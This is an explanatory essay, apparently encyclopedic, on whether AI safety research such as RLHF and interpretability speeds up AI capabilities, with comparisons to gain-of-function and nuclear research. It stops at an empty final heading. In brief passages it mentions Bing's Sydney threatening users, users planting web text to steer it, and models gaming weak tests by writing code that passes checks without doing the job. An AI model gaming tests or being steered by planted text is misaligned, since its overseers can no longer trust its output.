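# Does AI safety research advance AI capabilities? A comparison with gain-of-function virology and nuclear research

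## How research meant to protect can add to a danger

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm artificial intelligence systems might cause. It includes training methods that make a system follow instructions, tools for examining the inside of a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI), and tests of whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Since at least the early 2020s, some researchers have worried that part of this work makes AI more powerful as well as safer, and that the gain in power may outweigh the gain in safety. In *ASI existential risk*, an essay on machines far more intelligent than people, Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work, however well meant, "speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities".

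This claim often comes with a stronger one, that alignment is unlike other protective research. A seat belt does not make a car faster, but on this view progress on alignment advances the technology it is meant to make safe. If that is right, alignment researchers have little to learn from how other fields handled their dangers. Virology and nuclear research are obvious tests of this claim, because scientists in both fields have had to ask whether work meant to protect people was adding to the danger.

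### The terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) treats it as one of four branches of safety research. Alignment deals with hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power. The other three are robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations; monitoring, which helps people spot hazards; and systemic safety, which covers the wider setting in which people use AI. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and tests for dangerous abilities would both fall under monitoring. The worry about speeding up AI extends to them too, so people in this debate often say "alignment" when they mean safety research as a whole.

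Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare the difference between capabilities and aims to the one in ethics between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. A more capable model can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage, either on its own or when someone malicious uses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore describe the effect of greater capabilities on safety as mixed.

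They worry that a researcher who tries to raise a model's safety score may also raise its general ability, which they call a "capabilities externality". Capability spillover is a slightly wider term for any gain in AI capabilities, or in investment in them, caused by work done for safety. The definition includes investment because it pays for computing power and staff, which produce capabilities later.

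Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an early forum post comparing AI work with such experiments, borrows an example from Wikipedia. Influenza B infects humans and harbour seals, and a mutation that let it infect rabbits would count as a gain of function. Creating this mutation could show which part of the virus's genome determines the species it infects, and so help researchers design drugs. Gain-of-function research is disputed when it makes a pathogen more dangerous.

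Entanglement means that the same research both reduces a danger and adds to it. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for safety tests whose scores track general ability, but it also describes the wider problem, in which better underlying capabilities can make a model more truthful while raising the risk that someone turns it into a weapon. Research can also add to a danger without anyone intending harm, through an accident or ordinary commercial success.

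### Three routes from protection to danger

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT a product that the public wanted. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in 2022 that developers were training language models on user preferences in summarising, answering questions and writing code, and that this can amount to making the models more intelligent in general, since "users prefer smarter models". They suggested that researchers who want to reduce this effect should model lasting human values, such as friendship or knowledge, instead of preferences about tasks.

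Some safety researchers have conceded that their own work could add to the danger. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, aims to make AI safer by improving reward models, which predict how highly people will rate an output. It accepts that progress on reward models may bring further capability gains and hasten the risk from advanced AI. But it argues that better feedback methods help most where a goal is hard to specify, as in alignment research, and so narrow the gap with tasks whose goals are easy to write down. That defence depends on who benefits more from the method later. A large direct effect is unlikely, because the experiments used small simulated control problems.

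Safety research can make a technology more wanted without making it more capable. Nielsen argues that technical alignment makes systems controllable, and that controllable systems attract commercial and military development. Something similar happens outside AI. A coal plant that captures its carbon is easier to defend and may run for longer, and an airline with a good safety record sells more tickets. In fusion research, better containment also makes a better reactor, because a reactor has to contain its fuel to produce any energy.

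**Reused knowledge.** People can use protective research for other purposes. An interpretability researcher who works out how a network handles text, in order to check its reasoning, may give an engineer the idea for a faster design. Reuse can also add to a danger without making systems more capable. *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) calls alignment methods "dual-use technologies" because methods for preventing harmful output can also help a censor prevent unwelcome output.

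Research meant to protect people can be dangerous to carry out as well as to publish. In 2011 virologists made bird flu spread between ferrets to learn how it might come to spread between people. This meant creating the virus they feared, so an accident was possible whether or not they published. Publication then added the risk that others would reuse the work.

These routes call for different remedies. A sealed laboratory can contain a virus, and secrecy can slow the spread of a finding, but neither does much about a training method that results in a product millions of people want.

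### Differential technological development

The standard way of thinking about such trade-offs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom doubted that a ban could keep people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least where it needs neither rare materials nor large factories. But he argued that people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

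Bostrom called developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, with an exception for work by countries "we identify as responsible". Research that helps both should therefore be judged by whether it advances protection faster than danger, rather than rejected just because it helps both.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recast the idea as advice for research funders and regulators. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes three kinds of technology worth developing sooner. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture modifies a power plant. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the risk without changing the basic technology. Substitutes, such as solar power, do the same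 job with less risk.

By these definitions, alignment is a safety technology because it changes the AI system itself. This partly explains the suspicion around it, since someone who alters a dangerous thing has more opportunity to make it more powerful in the process than someone who builds a barrier around it.

The most serious difficulty with the approach is that people disagree about which technologies protect. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield. A country behind a shield has less to fear from retaliation and may be readier to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Vaccines can also help an attacker who withholds them from the other side. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, on the grounds that it would help with other risks such as nanotechnology, but Nielsen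 suspects that few people would now classify it that way.

Sandberg grants that foresight often fails. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks danger is easier to predict when it follows from a defining feature of the work, as when virologists make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, than when the technology is general-purpose. By that standard, the virologist has a clearer warning than an alignment researcher with a new training method, who may never reach a comparable point at which the hazard is plain.

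Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that AI safety researchers report how much a method improves a safety goal and how much it improves signs of general ability, such as scores on Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They want safety work to improve the balance between safety and general ability, and to make systems safer than they would have become "by default".

### Counting what others would have done anyway

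That last condition matters because two research projects with identical results can have opposite effects. Let H be the hazard that a piece of research adds and B the protection it brings, both in the same unit of risk. Let r_h be the share of the hazard that others would soon have supplied anyway, and r_b the corresponding share of the protection. These shares measure the replaceability of the research.

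With the research, risk changes by H − B. Without it, others would still have changed risk by r_h × H − r_b × B. Subtracting the second from the first gives the effect of doing the work:

**net change in risk = (1 − r_h)H − (1 − r_b)B**

A positive result means more risk. The numbers below are invented. In every row, the project adds 10 units of hazard and 6 of protection, so only the replaceability shares differ.

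| r_h | r_b | Hazard others would not have added | Protection others would not have supplied | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 4.8 | +3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 4.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.6 | +1.4 |

In the top row, hardly anyone else would have done the work, and the project makes the world more dangerous. In the middle row, others were about to produce most of the hazard but little of the protection, so the same project makes the world safer. In the bottom row, nearly all the protection was coming anyway, so the project is harmful again. With r_b at 0.2, the project's net effect changes sign when r_h passes 0.52.

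More generally, as long as others would not have supplied all of the protection, the research reduces risk when B/H is greater than (1 − r_h)/(1 − r_b). If the two shares are equal, protection has to exceed hazard. If they differ, a project can reduce risk even though its hazard exceeds its protection, or increase risk even though its protection is larger.

This makes it tempting to exaggerate r_h. Any laboratory can say that a rival would have made the same discovery next year. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that general capabilities are "obviously not neglected", which supports a high r_h for many AI advances, though they conclude from it that safety researchers can leave that work to others. The excuse also fails for a field as a whole. If ten laboratories each go ahead because the other nine would have done so, each may be right that its own contribution was small, but together they have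 still produced the whole hazard.

The shares also depend on the period over which they are measured. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", according to which humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research and development effectively stop. If so, both shares approach 1 over a long enough period, and the formula gives a net change of zero for any research. But the formula leaves out the order in which capabilities arrive, which matters. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long-range sea voyages, and the New World escaped its massive pandemics. In practice, estimating r_h means asking how much of the hazard others would have produced within a few years, and whether the protection would have been ready by then.

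Nobody can measure H and B in a real case as precisely as the table states them. The hazard may be a small chance of an enormous loss, while the protection may be a modest yearly benefit. The formula still helps show which estimate a disagreement depends on.

### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to a flu laboratory, a weapons test and a language model:

1. **What were the researchers trying to protect against?** The answer identifies the benefit, B, and how directly the work bore on it.
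2. **Which route did the hazard take?** It may have come through a better or more wanted product, through reused knowledge, or from the study itself.
3. **How large was the hazard against what would have happened anyway?** This takes in both H and r_h, and it usually calls for evidence about rivals who were close to the same result.
4. **Could the researchers have got the benefit more safely?** For gain-of-function work, Sandberg suggests advancing universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogens under study, or building deliberate weak points into the organisms.
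5. **What could contain the hazard?** Candidates include physical barriers, secrecy, control over materials and limits on who may use the result. Each depends on there being something to lock up or someone able to withhold it.

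## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the alignment researchers who developed RLHF, one of the methods used to train it, have since publicly debated how much their work sped up AI, so the case is unusually well documented.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. This teaches it a great deal, but the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained this way. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

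In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to do what a prompt asks. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, needs no reinforcement learning. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.

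Let x be a prompt, y_w the answer a person preferred and y_l the answer they passed over. The reward model r gives each answer a score. Training adjusts r to make this loss as small as possible on average:

**loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))**

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a predicted 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Chess ratings likewise use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt.

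In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm. It maximises the average of:

**r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))**

The first term is the reward. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage began, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

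The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like. It learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, and its scores become less reliable as the answers get stranger. Without a penalty, training can favour odd text that the reward model overrates.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a score, and somebody usually has to write down how to calculate the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. It is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough definition may produce a robot that scores well without doing what its owner wanted. But people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, and using their judgments to train the robot would be a step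 towards making advanced AI pursue the goals people actually have. The paper's introduction also describes a potential gain in capabilities, since overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

Paul Christiano, the first author, explained his motives more fully in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people judge an AI system's actions by their likely consequences, and train the system to take the actions they judged best. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a capable system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to respond. The remedies that interested him, such as having AI assistants help the human judges, also depended on learning from expensive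 human judgements. Before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought learning this way was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and considered a first experiment with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. A language-model prototype that year did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team after Irving left for DeepMind, and a follow-up paper developed the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

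He still defends this work, though he rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He mainly argues that researchers could not study the harder problems properly until somebody had built the basic method and seen where it failed.

### What the experiments found

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. The learning system never saw the real score. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for it to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning that could see the score. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert the system failed to clear the first level, but in the racing game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm that could see the score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to passing other cars.

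The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring formula, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Human feedback was no longer too expensive to use. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

One variation showed how a learned reward can go wrong. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, which led to very long rallies. In that experiment, they fixed the problem by asking people for new comparisons as the system's behaviour changed.

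With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method to a product it was already selling. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Contractors also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

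The improvement also took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. A company interested only in better products could have reached the same conclusion.

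InstructGPT was also safer than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but more than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm.

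RLHF lowered the model's scores on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage. The model then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged on the other three. So the contractors preferred a model that did slightly worse on several standard tests.

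A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on a set of multiple-choice exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from its initial training on text. GPT-4 also scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. RLHF is unlikely to explain that jump, because the version of GPT-3.5 tested was the one behind ChatGPT, which had already been trained with RLHF.

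The test conditions favored the model without RLHF. Each prompt included worked examples from a similar exam. These showed the model what kind of answer to give, and an ordinary user would rarely supply them. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of performance on longer tasks. Even so, RLHF seems to have added little to GPT-4's raw ability. It made that ability easier for people to use and changed some specific behaviors. GPT-4 became much better at avoiding common misconceptions, but worse at estimating how likely its answers were to be right.

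Capability spillover includes investment as well as raw ability, and investors respond to products that people want to use.

### Ten billion dollars, and how many weeks?

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He thought that safety research in general contributed only a small part of the progress in capabilities, since few people did it and they were not trying to speed up that progress.

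Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, found this baffling. In the comments he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off the race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of that effect.

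Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was easy for anyone to try, and that it went viral because people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. As evidence, he pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The side-by-side comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better from the day it came out.

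InstructGPT offers a cleaner test of the same point because its researchers also had a model of the same size trained only by imitation. Contractors preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works "nearly as well", though a model that loses most comparisons can still be good enough to sell.

The argument about the $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside large companies, a much broader definition than Christiano had in mind. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to accept an increase of that size.

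He had also objected that if every important event in AI got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Someone replied that independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent events that could each raise or lower investment by $10 billion would typically shift the total by about $100 billion, because the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of events.

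Habryka and Christiano still disagreed about what the money did. They gave estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive, but these estimates answered different questions:

| Who | What they imagined removing | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
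| Christiano | A 2–5% increase in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or less than one if it lasted a single year |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

Christiano called the last figure a wild guess. He estimated that he was among the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten.

### How much of the gap is replaceability?

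Replaceability accounts for little of the difference between the first two rows. Christiano did think that people would soon have noticed language models anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. But Habryka's figure was higher mostly because he guessed that a dollar attracted by ChatGPT did three to five times as much to hasten general AI as an average dollar of AI investment, since more of it went directly towards that goal. Applied to Christiano's 1–2 weeks, this multiplier gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka then allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

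Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which on his figures comes to at least 4–8 weeks. The middle of that range, 42 days, is 14 times Christiano's estimate of a "few days" for RLHF, if "few" means three. Using Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT, but still giving RLHF half the credit, reduces the 42 days to about nine. Disagreement about ChatGPT therefore accounts for a factor of nearly five, leaving a factor of about three.

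Replaceability can explain at most that remaining factor at this step, and the factor also has to cover other differences. Christiano gave RLHF less than half the credit, and he was estimating one person's contribution, while Habryka was discussing the whole method. If replaceability explained the entire factor, r_h (the share of the hazard that others would soon have supplied anyway) would be about two-thirds. Someone who accepted Habryka's 42 days would need an r_h of 93% to reach the same three days.

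There is some evidence that r_h was high. Christiano and colleagues listed a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. They applied that approach at a larger scale. Christiano also argued that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him.

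Habryka was unconvinced. He said Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka also knew of no other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind also trained a dialogue system with human judgements, described in a 2022 paper that OpenAI cites, but Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, had started OpenAI's language-model team. This shows that the method spread through a small group of people. It is harder to tell whether others would have developed it once it was commercially valuable.

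Habryka also complained that, in his experience, people who worked on RLHF would say both that the work might never happen without them and that it would do little to speed up AI. In the accounting formula, defenders of RLHF need a low r_b, meaning that its protection depends on them, and a high r_h, meaning that its hazard would arise without them.

Christiano answered that his team developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have developed it later, once it did. He argued that doing it early let safety researchers start on the next problem sooner. But he also conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with models as small as GPT-3. He had expected techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could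 therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime, in which case much of the benefit that justified the risk did not come early.

### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation on chat transcripts, without RLHF. Habryka took this as new evidence for his side. If Gwern was right, Sydney was what a company got from the next best method, and Habryka thought it was not commercially viable.

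The two chatbots differed in more than RLHF, which makes them less useful as a natural experiment. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting text online to steer it. Another reply argued that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. The whole comparison also depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the system.

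Sydney did draw attention to a chatbot's worst answers, which average scores can miss. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers. If the commenter is right, RLHF could have mattered a great deal commercially even though text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than its predecessor.

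### Would a later awakening have been safer?

Christiano also offered a defence that does not depend on the size of the effect. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a gap between what AI systems could do and what people realised they could do. The underlying models would have kept improving while the public and investors underestimated them. When people caught on, spending would have grown faster from a lower base, and the change would have been more abrupt. He preferred a world in which training the first AI systems able to transform society costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, presumably because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly.

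The argument also relies on his view that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous. If so, time gained early, when there is little to study, is worth less than time gained later. He expected such effects together to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

If this reasoning holds, it applies to far more than RLHF, because almost any advance that reveals what existing models can do would reduce the overhang, including work by people with no interest in safety. The reasoning also assumes that drawing attention to AI early did not itself add much to the eventual pace of progress. Habryka mainly worried that it had. ChatGPT brought in more competitors, and he thought regulation would be much harder to achieve with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome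 rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more willing to support regulation.

Christiano thought that safety-minded researchers had probably done more harm by helping to train language models at all than by developing RLHF. This is an odd claim to make in a defence of RLHF, because the two kinds of work were hard to separate in practice. By Christiano's own account, Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models before it could test RLHF on them.

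When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training in March 2023, citing competition as well as safety, it was too late to keep RLHF secret. A 2017 paper had already described the method in full, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report named RLHF and cited that paper.

### Reasoning models and answers a program can check

The 2023 dispute was about RLHF, which barely changed exam scores, but a related method has since changed them a great deal. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they learn to do so partly through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this training as central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. At large scale, it leads models to write longer chains of reasoning and makes them substantially better at complex problems, according to *Low-probability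 Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025). If RLHF led to this method, the 2023 estimates may have missed RLHF's largest effect on capabilities.

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and describes the method as the existing RLHF objective with a checking function in place of the reward model. In the formula above, r(x, y) becomes a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. The drift penalty often remains, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) likewise lists the reward-model stage as something RLVR removes, and the drift penalty and the PPO algorithm as things it can keep.

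Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose two out of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0. The average is 0.25, so correct answers are 0.75 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the main difficulty in RLHF is that human opinions are noisy and inconsistent, whereas in RLVR the difficulty is often that success is rare.

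RLVR therefore builds partly on RLHF, but it drops the human comparisons and the reward model, which made RLHF an alignment method. Training on a score that a computer can calculate is an older idea, and systems learned Atari games that way before 2017. *Tulu 3* also names other forerunners, including methods that improve a model's reasoning using its own solutions, and reinforcement learning on the results of running code. RLHF contributed an objective that worked for language models and several years of practice in using it. That may have made reasoning models arrive sooner, but with so many other routes to the same idea, r_h was probably high.

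In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hoped to apply reinforcement learning "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". RLVR goes back to simple goals, such as getting the right number or passing a test. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but as with the egg-scrambling robot, a model can still exploit a weak test, for example by writing code that passes every check without doing the job.

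Developers still use RLHF for tasks that a program can't check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that RLVR suits mathematics and code that are easy to check, but not tasks that are hard to verify. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make a task checkable if possible, and otherwise to use a learned reward model, as for open-ended helpfulness. Developers can also use both kinds of training on the same model. *Tulu 3* describes training first on preferences and then on checkable answers.

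## Interpretability research and new model architectures

RLHF added to AI capabilities by making models into better products. Interpretability research usually doesn't change the model, so its risk comes mainly from people reusing its findings. In the best-documented example, an Anthropic paper from March 2022 led to a new model architecture by that December.

Training a neural network produces billions of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, tries to reverse-engineer the model's computation. With good enough tools, safety researchers could check how a model reached an answer.

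### Induction heads

Language models can pick up a pattern from the text in their input without any change to their parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, makes a model's behaviour after a long text hard to predict. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the mechanism behind it. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help researchers fix current safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models.

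They studied Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads let each token draw on information from earlier ones. An induction head completes a simple pattern:

**[A][B] … [A] → [B]**

Suppose a text reads "Ada Quill opened the letter. Ada". An induction head makes "Quill" a more likely next word. A head in an earlier layer first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" carries the information that it followed "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the induction head looks for a token with that record and finds "Quill". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the name "Ada Quill" need not have appeared in the training data.

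Olsson and colleagues examined 34 Transformers during training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Changes to the architecture that shifted one of these events also shifted the other. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational, and the researchers present their main claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, as a hypothesis.

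Later work supports part of this claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on an artificial prediction task to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

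### A test for cheaper architectures

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. If N is the number of tokens, the cost of those comparisons grows with N². State space models (SSMs) avoid them by keeping a running summary of the text, called the state. At each step i, an SSM updates its state x using the new input u, and then produces an output y:

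**xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ**

**yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ**

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which then stay the same throughout the text, so the whole calculation can run as a convolution. The computation this takes grows with N log N, where N is the number of tokens. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the number of comparisons in attention by 10,000, but multiplies N log N by only about 170.

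SSMs already had this advantage in 2022, but they were worse than Transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason using two small tests. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the argument that the ability to pass such tests explains most in-context learning. In the induction-head test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". These are the accuracies for two-layer models, in per cent:

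| Model | Induction-head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an earlier SSM | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier SSM | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier SSMs were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens with each other. They designed H3 to do both:

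**output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)**

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, each produced by its own learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The shift SSM delays K by a step, so the model can see the previous token alongside the current one. The diagonal SSM can hold information for the rest of the text. Here is how a part of the layer that watches for the key "a" could process "a 2 c 4 a":

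| Token read | Was the previous token "a"? | Stored value | Is the current token "a"? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | None | Yes | None |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | No | None |
| c | No | 2 | No | None |
| 4 | No | 2 | No | None |
| a | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |

The first multiplication decides whether to store a value, and the second decides whether to release it.

This closely resembles an induction head. The shift plays the same role as the earlier head, which records what came before each token. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch an attention model that solves associative recall. They say that the construction by Olsson and colleagues inspired this model, and that the model's first layer approximates the same shift.

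But H3 had other sources. Fu and colleagues say that linear attention, an older way of reducing the compute attention needs, loosely inspired the layer, and they cite a 2016 paper for the associative recall test. Interpretability research gave them a reason to think that these toy tests mattered for real language, and probably a hint about how to pass them. SSMs already scaled more efficiently than attention, so that advantage didn't come from interpretability.

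### How much the new layer was worth

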